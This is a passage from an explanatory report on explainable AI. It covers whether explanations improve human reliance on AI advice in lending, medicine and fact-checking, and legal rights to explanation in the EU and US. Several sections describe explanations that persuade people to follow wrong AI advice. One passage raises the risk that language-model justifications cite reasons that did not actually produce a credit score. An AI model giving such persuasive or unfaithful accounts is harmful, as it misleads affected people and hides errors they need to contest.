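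Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and concluded that people's stated trust does not show whether they rely on advice appropriately. How often they agree with the advice doesn't show this either, since they might have reached the same answer alone. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments asked people for a decision both before and after showing them the advice. Researchers can then count how often people switch from a wrong answer to the correct one advised, and how often they keep a right answer when the advice is wrong. Twenty of the experiments used novices, so the results are weaker evidence about professionals.

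People can report more or less trust in an AI system than their behaviour suggests. Everett and colleagues report that people sometimes say they trust a system but don't use it, perhaps because the technology makes them anxious or the stakes are high. In two surveys, Malle and colleagues found that an AI's advice persuaded people as strongly as a human's, even though people consistently reported trusting the AI less.

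*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, compared participants' stated trust with what they used to reach their decisions. Those who trusted the AI more used its explanations slightly more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the underlying evidence less often (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Some distrust probably helped people in this case, because it led them to check the evidence.

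Researchers disagree about what the questionnaires measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same correlations but treats the trust questionnaire as a measure of "subjective reliance". Everett and colleagues note that many questionnaires mix questions about whether people trust a system with questions about whether it is reliable. By Jacovi and colleagues' definition, the answers do not measure trust if participants have nothing to lose.

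### Explaining a court ruling to the person who lost

Trust is especially hard to judge when it makes people less likely to challenge a decision. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release, describes an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

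| Average on a seven-point scale | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Even with an explanation, participants were on average more inclined to appeal than not. They were also only imagining a loss, and people who intend to appeal may not do so.

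Fewer appeals are a benefit if the people who give up had sound rulings, since they avoid the cost and delay of a hopeless case, but a harm if wrong rulings go unchallenged. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases and 100 of the rulings are wrong. Without explanations, 600 people appeal, including 60 of those with wrong rulings. Explanations reduce the total to 400. If they reassure everyone equally, only 40 of the wrong rulings are appealed, but if they help people recognise mistakes, 90 might be. The averages in the press release are compatible with both outcomes.

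The researchers' account of why trust rose is somewhat concerning. Feeling respected was the strongest factor, making up 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Courts can produce this effect without any AI. In a study by Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023), participants given a fair procedure trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the ruling than those given an unfair one.

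Respectful treatment is valuable in itself, and the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) finds that evaluations of AI in the justice system too rarely measure fairness, comprehension and legitimacy. A considerate explanation may well warrant trust that the court will treat people with respect, but it does not warrant trust in the AI's accuracy, because a court can explain a bad recommendation just as considerately as a good one. Researchers could use Jacovi and colleagues' test to distinguish these two kinds of trust. They would give some participants an explanation that reveals a mistake, such as a conviction belonging to someone else, and see whether those participants became more likely to appeal.

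## Whether explanations help people decide better

Over-reliance means following a network's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as following good advice and rejecting bad advice.

A narrower definition, in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), also depends on what the person thought beforehand. It covers only people who were wrong and switched to the AI's right answer, or who were right and ignored its wrong one. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, likewise measure over-reliance and under-reliance only when the person and the AI initially disagree.

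### An AI that is right 80% of the time

Suppose a network advises a loan officer on 1,000 applications. The question is whether the applicant will repay, yes or no, and the network is right about 800 of them. The officer follows a share a of the right recommendations and a share b of the wrong ones. With only two possible answers, anyone who rejects wrong advice ends up right, so the officer's accuracy is

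0.8a + 0.2(1 − b)

| Right advice followed (a) | Wrong advice followed (b) | Officer's accuracy | Network's errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 62% | 30% |
| 90% | 90% | 74% | 10% |
| 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| 90% | 50% | 82% | 50% |

Suppose the only effect of explanations is that the officer follows the network's advice 90% of the time instead of 70%, whether the advice is good or bad. Accuracy rises by 12 percentage points, which would look like a success in an experiment that measured only accuracy. But the officer now catches 20 of the network's 200 errors instead of 60, and is no better at telling good advice from bad. The bank would get better results by using the network alone.

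To beat the network, the officer has to reject wrong advice more often than right advice, and a small gap isn't enough. Following 90% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong gives only 78%. The formula exceeds 0.8 only if

0.2(1 − b) > 0.8(1 − a)

which means rejecting wrong advice more than four times as often as right advice. In the last row of the table the officer rejects 50% of the wrong advice and 10% of the right, a ratio of five. For a network that is right with probability p, the ratio has to exceed p/(1 − p). At 95% accuracy that is 19, so the better the network, the harder it is for a person to improve on it.

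Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally. A hospital may care more about catching a few more tumours than about avoiding a larger number of false alarms, so it needs to know a and b separately.

### The average effect is small

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies of classification tasks, in which people choose among fixed answers. The results are standardised differences, meaning the gap between two groups' average accuracy divided by the typical spread within a group.

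| People with explained AI advice, compared with | Participants | Standardised difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with no advice | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| People with AI advice but no explanation | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If people's scores typically vary by 10 percentage points, these differences are about 5 points and 1 point. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the AI's answer, and explanations add little.

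Even the 1 point may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted the result. One common problem was a poor description of how the researchers had assigned people to groups. In the comparison with unexplained advice, the difference was 0.05 in studies at low risk, which was not statistically significant, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in those at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average difference fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

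A small average could result from large benefits in some settings and harm in others, but there is only limited evidence of this. When Haag removed five unusual results, the average stayed at about 0.10 and most of the variation between studies disappeared.

The kind of explanation made no clear difference either. Attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, and chance could account for the gaps between them. Haag suspects that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than its type. This is plausible for counterfactuals, since telling a loan officer what an applicant would have to change doesn't help the officer predict a default.

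Unlike Haag's analysis, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates right advice from wrong. In this experiment, the AI based its advice on several kinds of data. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave a separate one for each kind of data. The explanations did not measurably reduce how often participants overrode wrong advice, but the paper warns against concluding that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

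### Visual puzzles and logic questions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation by revealing them one at a time. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern is missing. The students first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could change their answer after each step. The explanation was either a heatmap or a short text written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

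| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved students' accuracy but barely changed their confidence. Reading the explanation made them more confident without making them more accurate. When the AI was wrong, they were right 33.7% of the time both before and after reading the explanation. With only 27 students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

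In a second experiment, 100 students each attempted ten hard puzzles. Those who worked alone got 24.6% right. Four other groups saw answers from an AI that was right on six of the ten. One of these groups saw only the answers, while the others also saw a heatmap, a written explanation or the AI's probability for each option. The four groups scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them.

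Cohen and colleagues also measured error recovery, which is how often someone rejects a wrong AI answer and finds the right one among a puzzle's eight options. Students with written explanations recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. This gap suggests that the explanations hid the errors but doesn't establish it, because the test for differences among the four groups gave p = 0.055, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The written explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI models, whose mistakes may not have been equally easy to spot.

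The third experiment had a very different result. Eighty students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers again chose the questions so that the AI answered six correctly.

| What students saw | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
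| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read the AI's own explanations followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to beat the AI's score of 60%. This is good evidence that explanations can improve people's judgment, although even these students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

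One reason for caution is that each group had only 20 students, all from scientific and technical subjects. The paper also prints identical test statistics for error recovery and accuracy, so one is probably a copying mistake. Finally, an AI that is wrong 40% of the time leaves people plenty of room to improve on it, since the ratio they have to exceed is only 1.5 by the formula above.

### Checking facts with the evidence to hand

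The fact-checking study *Show me the evidence* gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI verdict of true or false. Half the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. They used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, which shows that they could often tell correct verdicts from wrong ones.

Explanations did not account for this. The gap between the two rates was 37 percentage points for people who got no explanation, 37 for those who read reasons for the verdict, and 39 for those who read why the AI was uncertain. These rates can't be turned into an accuracy score, because "do more research" is not an answer about the claim.

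Everyone in the study could open two source documents next to the claim. Among participants without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. People with an explanation read less of the evidence but judged the verdicts about as well. The documents may have helped everyone spot wrong verdicts, but the study had no group without them to test this.

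### Doctors

Medicine is a demanding test of explanations. Doctors have information that the network lacks, so they have a real chance of catching its errors, and an error they miss can injure a patient.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Thirty-four explicitly measured the effect on decisions, and the review classes 23 of those (68%) as positive. That share overstates how useful explanations are, because some of the 23 studies compare doctors who had explained AI advice with doctors who had no AI.

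One study included in the review's count, *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, shows the problem clearly. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to tell the most aggressive type of glioma, a brain tumour, from less aggressive types on 25 MRI scans. As in the puzzle experiment, the doctors first judged each scan without help, then saw the AI's answer, then saw a heatmap of the regions that had influenced that answer. The AI was right on 88% of the scans.

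| | Alone | With the AI's answer | With the answer and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Doctor right when the AI was right (670 decisions) | 576 | 612 | 616 |
| Doctor right when the AI was wrong (89 decisions) | 50 | 42 | 43 |

After seeing the AI's answer, the doctors corrected 36 mistakes and made 8 new ones. After seeing the heatmaps, they changed only 13 more decisions, 9 for the better and 4 for the worse, and the gain in accuracy was not significant (p = 0.35). Neither form of help made the doctors significantly more accurate than the AI alone.

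Srinivasan and Thomason's way of counting shows that these doctors were more inclined to ignore good advice than to accept bad advice, which the averages hide. In 94 decisions the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the doctor switched in only 36, so under-reliance was 62%. In 50 decisions the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the doctor switched in 8, so over-reliance was 16%. The heatmaps barely changed this tendency.

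Jin and colleagues think the heatmaps failed because they gave no explicit reasons and described no clinical features that a doctor could use to spot a wrong prediction. A careless choice of method doesn't explain the failure, since the team had compared 16 heatmap methods and picked the one that best reflected the network's decision process.

Other studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review had similar results. In an emergency department, 45 physicians saw AI predictions with heatmaps while treating real patients and did not change their diagnoses. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, adding more detail to the explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy. An experiment with 92 radiologists found that heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect suggestions, even with numerical descriptions added. However, people rather than an AI had designed those explanations.

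Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations make doctors safer, for instance by including cases that the AI got wrong. Two found that explanations improved safety, two found that they worsened it, one found no effect, and one had mixed results. Most of the evidence is also weak. The review rates only eight studies as having a low risk of bias, and about two-thirds of the studies involved ten or fewer clinicians.

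### Trials in which doctors did better

Some recent trials found benefits. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images. The explanations named features that dermatologists look for and marked them on the image. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on melanomas and on moles, was 79.9% when the dermatologists saw only the AI's answer and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

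The gain was statistically significant, but the explanations may not be the only cause. The dermatologists had seen the same images in the first phase, when the AI gave no explanations, and some may have improved because they were seeing them a second time.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 101 American radiologists to separate groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases. One group had no help, and the others had advice from GPT-4, a language model several generations old by 2026. The advice was a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

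Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results. Radiologists who read it scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without help, 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis, and 9.7 points higher than those who saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors find and correct the model's errors.

Their data only partly support this conclusion. GPT-4 got 80% of diagnoses right when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, so the step-by-step group received better advice. That group still came out ahead after the researchers adjusted for the model's correctness. But they found no significant effect when they kept only the cases that all three versions had got right or all three had got wrong.

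Radiologists followed 30% of the model's wrong diagnoses when these came with step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% when they came with little or no explanation, so the reasoning did not help them reject more errors than the bare diagnosis did. When the model listed five diagnoses instead, they followed 63% to 80% of its wrong first choices. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything else. GPT-4 alone still outperformed every group of radiologists.

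The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which clinicians given explanations were better overall at agreeing with correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. It also links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians found highly reassuring.

### Cheaper checking, or persuasion

Fok and Weld, and Vasconcelos and colleagues, have proposed a reason for these mixed results. They suggest that an explanation improves decisions if it makes the AI's answer easier to check. An explanation that doesn't do this can still persuade people by making the answer sound better supported, so they follow more of the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong.

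Whether it makes sense to check an AI's answer depends partly on how long the check takes. As a rough example, suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time, each uncaught mistake gives its user 30 minutes of extra work, and a check always reveals a mistake. A check then saves 6 minutes on average, so it is worth doing if it takes two minutes but not if it takes ten. An explanation that shortens the check from ten minutes to two would therefore lead people to catch errors they now miss. If the AI improves until it is wrong only 5% of the time, a check saves 1.5 minutes on average, and even the two-minute check is no longer worth doing.

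This account fits Cohen and colleagues' experiments fairly well. A student can check each step of a written argument against the text of a logic question and notice where it goes wrong. For a visual puzzle, the student has to translate the words back into shapes and positions, which may take as much effort as solving the puzzle. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the difference, but note that the two experiments also used different AI models and explanations of different quality.

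It also fits the results for heatmaps. A heatmap on a brain scan shows a surgeon which areas the network was sensitive to, but the surgeon still has to decide what kind of tumour is there. By contrast, a dermatologist who reads that a mole has an irregular border can check this by looking at the border.

In lending, an explanation can make only some errors easy to check. Nobody can verify on the day of the application whether the applicant will default. But if a SHAP chart shows that the network gave great weight to a missed payment, the loan officer might look into it and discover that the missed payment belongs to someone else. If every input is correct and the network has misjudged the applicant, the chart gives the officer little to check.

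*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises more direct evidence from an experiment on answers from language models. Explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, as the persuasion account predicts. People relied less on incorrect answers when the answer cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself, both of which give readers something to check.

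Some findings fit this account less well. In the logic experiment, experts' explanations should have been at least as easy to check as the AI's, yet students who read them did much worse. Explanations can also help by supplying information. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* studied how people without medical training understand radiology reports. When both the reader and the AI were wrong, seeing the explanation for the AI's prediction moved readers towards the right answer. They may have used information from the explanation without accepting the AI's conclusion.

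Ud Din and colleagues think explanations help by making doctors compare cases. They cite a study of 16 clinicians whose accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar past cases, and another of 10 clinicians in which the system presented evidence both for and against a diagnosis. Both studies are small, but they suggest that it helps to give doctors material for their own judgment as well as reasons for the AI's answer.

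Persuasive explanations can also be useful if they push people toward better decisions. Srinivasan and Thomason found that doctors with high trust in a simulated AI accepted 26% of its misdiagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers therefore showed reasons for the AI's answer when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. In experiments with doctors and with laypeople answering science questions, this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%.

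The method depends on knowing how much someone trusts the AI at a given moment. Srinivasan and Thomason asked participants about their trust after every question, which would be tiresome in a clinic. When they tried to infer trust from people's behaviour instead, they could not reliably predict when it was too high or too low.

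## Accountability and the legal right to an explanation

Explanations rarely help doctors or loan officers catch many more of a network's errors, so some wrong decisions will reach the people they affect. Those people need accountability, which means that an identifiable party must answer for the decision and face consequences if its answer is inadequate. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, may have to answer to the applicant, a regulator or a court for the accuracy of its data or the criteria it used. If its answer is inadequate, it may have to reverse the refusal, pay compensation or stop using the network.

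The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, uses "accountability" in much the same sense. Article 5(2) applies to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The controller is responsible for following the regulation's principles, including accuracy and fairness, and must be able to show that it does.

### Explaining, justifying and auditing

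When the refused applicant from the loan example complains, the bank can work through the formula to show why the applicant scored 0, which is below the limit of 0.2. This explanation is complete and correct, but it doesn't show that the bank was right to refuse.

To justify the refusal, the bank has to give good reasons for it. It might show that most earlier borrowers with such low scores failed to repay, that the law lets lenders consider both features, and that it held every applicant to the same limit. An audit examines many decisions and the process around them, including whether the repayment records are accurate and whether staff ever overrule the network. Auditors can find that a system works well overall and still miss that this applicant's file contains somebody else's missed payment.

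Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, compares the first two tasks to the work of a judge. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them, not to report which neurons fired or how their mind wandered during the case. Philosophers of science make the same distinction between how someone reached a conclusion (the context of discovery) and the reasons that support it (the context of justification).

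### When nobody has to answer

Suppose a credit agency runs the loan network and sells its scores to the bank. The agency gives the refused applicant the whole formula and an exact SHAP calculation. When the applicant objects that the limit of 0.2 is too strict, the agency replies that it only supplies scores and the bank decides, while the bank says it follows the scores and doesn't know how the agency produces them. The applicant has a faithful explanation, but neither company has to justify the refusal.

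In *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, a case about the COMPAS risk score, American courts accepted that the score's workings could stay secret because, as Górski notes, there was a separate rationale for the decision. The judge still had to answer for the sentence, and a higher court could review it. But the secrecy meant that the defendant could not check how COMPAS had produced his score.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities relied on automated risk assessments because, in Górski's phrase, "computer said so", and these assessments contributed to discriminatory treatment. Families received no explanation, and no officials would answer for the results.

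### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can contest it, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

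Lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a full right to an explanation or only a limited right to be informed. The regulation explicitly mentions an explanation of the decision only in Recital 71, and recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding on their own.

National courts tended to require little explanation. According to Górski, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal required only aggregate weights, meaning how much each factor counts across all cases, and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. In the loan example, the applicant would learn that income and repayment record count equally, but not why the bank refused the loan. An adviser to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), argued that people should get both the general weights and the reasons for their own result.

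### SCHUFA: when a score counts as a decision

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, dealt with the gap in accountability between credit agency and lender. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

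The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low, so the score already affects the person significantly.

The judges also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would not have to explain anything because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain the score because it generally doesn't have the information. Because the CJEU treated the score itself as a decision, the agency now needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 to produce such scores, and it must give people information about the logic behind them.

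The ruling applies only when the score plays a determining role in the lender's decision, so it may not help someone whose lender treats the score as one factor among many.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must contain

In the second case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as insufficient. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her information, including a score, that showed very good credit standing, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

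The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to disclose more, and in October 2019 a federal court found that the agency had infringed the GDPR. The agency still provided nothing further, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to act because it thought the agency had done enough. CK sued again, and the second court asked an expert what she needed. The expert listed the data used, the formula, the value CK had received for each factor and the ranges of data that earn the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this.

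In February 2025, the CJEU largely settled the old dispute by holding that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard.

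The words "actually applied" matter for explanation methods, because they in effect require faithfulness as well as clarity.

The court also hinted at counterfactuals. According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. For example, the bank could tell the loan applicant that an income of 0.7 would have been enough. The court offered this as one suitable form of explanation but did not require it.

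A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much the person may see. According to the CJEU's summary of the ruling, a country cannot have a blanket rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austria did. CK may therefore never see all the evidence herself, but the independent authority or court can compare what the agency told her with what it did.

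### Newer European rules

The GDPR's strongest protections cover solely automated decisions and scores that largely determine a decision. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) is broader, applying whenever automated processing of personal data is involved in assessing someone's creditworthiness, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. The consumer can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask for a review. Member states must apply the national laws that implement the directive from 20 November 2026.

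Article 86 of the AI Act covers many other decisions. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, which includes systems for employment, education and access to essential services. If the decision significantly affects someone, that person can ask the organisation for an explanation, which must cover the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, so Górski concludes that people refused credit must rely on the Consumer Credit Directive instead.

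People probably cannot use Article 86 yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept the AI Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 and did not set a different date for Article 86. But it postponed most rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, including the rules that classify a system as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows. Someone who demanded an explanation in December 2026 would have to persuade a court that a system can be high-risk before those rules apply. The more natural reading is that the right has no practical effect until December 2027.

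Even then, the amended transitional rules apply the act to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private employer that starts using a recruitment system in 2027 and does not significantly change its design might therefore never have to give rejected candidates an explanation under Article 86.

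### Refused credit in the United States

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders that refuse credit to send an adverse-action notice with the specific reasons, or to tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The act makes no exception for neural networks. Regulation B, which implements it, requires lenders to give the principal reasons, and telling someone that their score was too low is not enough. The regulation's official commentary says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender can name "length of residence" as a reason without describing how it counted against the applicant.

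Attributions seem suited to this, since a lender can list the features with the largest shares. The lender has to choose a baseline, and the commentary accepts more than one. It allows the lender to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants.

Suppose applicants who barely pass have average scores of 0.4 for income and 0.8 for repayment record. Compared with them, the applicant at (0.3, 0.5) falls short by 0.1 and 0.3, so the main reason is the repayment record. If the baseline is instead the average of all applicants, say 0.6 on both, the shortfalls are 0.3 and 0.1, and the main reason is income. The lender can name both features when there are only two, but with a hundred features and room for four reasons, the choice of baseline can determine which reasons the applicant hears.

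### Whether current methods can meet these duties

| Duty | What the person should learn | Closest method | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Which of their data the system used, and how | Counterfactual or attribution | Steps outside the network, such as turning an address into an input |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The logic, risks and effects of the automated processing | Attribution | How the lender used the score |
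| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Attribution limited to a few features | The system's role |
| US adverse-action notice | The principal reasons | Attribution limited to a few features | Which comparison to make |

Much of the missing information listed in the table is about the organisation, and no analysis of a network can supply it. For example, a bank itself has to say whether its staff can overrule a score.

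In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten widely used methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, then weighted the properties by what each article of the AI Act requires. SHAP received 5 for naming only features that influenced the output and 5 for naming all of them. LIME received 2 for each, and DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, received 5 and 3.

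DiCE, LIME and anchors all scored 1 for stability, which means that two very similar inputs can get quite different explanations. This is awkward for counterfactuals, the form of explanation that the CJEU hinted at. If two neighbours with almost identical finances applied for the same loan, the bank might tell one to earn more and the other to repay a debt. Both answers could be true, but the neighbours might reasonably suspect that the bank had treated them differently.

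The ratings are expert judgments about how the ten methods compare, not measurements, so they are a rough guide. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers revised every one after consulting the literature. The top marks for SHAP apply to exact calculations, which many programs only approximate. Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove legal compliance. They also point out that the law doesn't require a fully personalised explanation and may call for one aimed at an average customer, which makes the task somewhat easier.

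### Górski's case for justification

Górski thinks better methods would not solve the problem. He argues that developers created explanation methods to find faults in their models, while consumers need knowledge they can act on. Neither a list of weights nor a notice that the bank used AI gives them that. In studies he cites, including his own, lawyers were unsure how to interpret texts in which LIME, SHAP or a heatmap method highlighted the important passages, because they were used to working with facts and arguments. Companies that hand over such output comply with the law in form only, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

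He therefore reads the right to an explanation as including a right to a justification. The lender should set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and show how they justify the decision. He compares a credit score to an expert's opinion in court. A Polish judge may follow the expert, but cannot justify a ruling merely by reporting the expert's conclusion. Similarly, a bank that relies on an agency's score should have to explain why the score warranted a refusal.

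This fits the Consumer Credit Directive quite well, because consumers who want to dispute an assessment need to be given reasons they can argue against. It fits other duties less well. An American lender must state its principal reasons but need not defend them, and Article 86 requires the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role. A short, faithful attribution with a plain description of the procedure could largely meet either duty.

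A justification can also hide the actual reasons for a decision. Górski suggests that language models could write justifications from the case file and the output of explanation methods, with logical rules to keep them accurate. If the text gave reasons that sounded legitimate but had not produced the score, the applicant would contest the wrong reasons on appeal. CK had much the same problem when the agency's information showed good credit. The CJEU's insistence on the procedure "actually applied" is a strong reason to require a faithful explanation alongside any justification.

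An explanation can also be useful when it concerns something the person cannot change. In one of Górski's examples, an applicant learns that the lender would have approved the loan if they had been 50 or younger. This gives them evidence that age affected the decision, which they can use to challenge the refusal.

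## Changing a decision and contesting it

The refused applicant at (0.3, 0.5) can respond in two ways. She can accept the bank's decision as correct and ask what she would have to change to get a loan next time, which researchers call recourse. Or she can contest the decision. Contestability is her ability to show that it was wrong and have it overturned.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes recourse as cooperative, because the applicant trusts the decision and wants advice about the next one. Contesting is adversarial, because the bank may prefer that she never finds its mistake. For recourse, she needs to know about things she can change, such as her income. To contest a decision, she often needs facts that she cannot change, such as her age, or that the bank has recorded wrongly.

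Wachter and colleagues nevertheless offered counterfactuals for both purposes. In their loan example, an applicant who is told that an income of £45,000 would have been enough learns how large a pay rise would make it worth reapplying. An applicant who already earns £50,000 learns that the lender has the wrong figure. An organisation may hold tens of thousands of items of data about one person, so it helps to know which few to check, which Wachter and colleagues call a "guided audit".

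### Where recourse goes wrong

Some explanations of a refusal give people nothing they can act on. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) studied the common practice of telling refused borrowers which features had the largest SHAP or LIME values. For one borrower, SHAP highlighted four features, including age, that the borrower either could not change or would not benefit from changing. A change in income or the number of credit lines could have reversed the refusal, but neither was on the list. Cheon and colleagues call such lists "reasons without recourse".

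They propose ranking features by responsiveness, the share of possible changes to one feature that would get the applicant the loan. Suppose our applicant can only raise her scores, and every higher value counts equally. She needs either an income of at least 0.7, which covers 43% of the values between 0.3 and 1, or a repayment record of at least 0.9, which covers 20% of those between 0.5 and 1. For someone at (0.1, 0.1), both shares are zero. Raising either score to 1 would bring the sum only to 1.1, short of the 1.2 needed, so this person has to improve both.

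For other people, no change would reverse the decision. In a small made-up dataset, the most accurate model refuses loans to everyone aged 60 or over, whatever their savings. Cheon and colleagues suggest that lenders could withhold explanations in such cases and alert developers or regulators. That would spare people useless advice, but it would also keep a 60-year-old from learning that age was the reason, which they might use to challenge the refusal.

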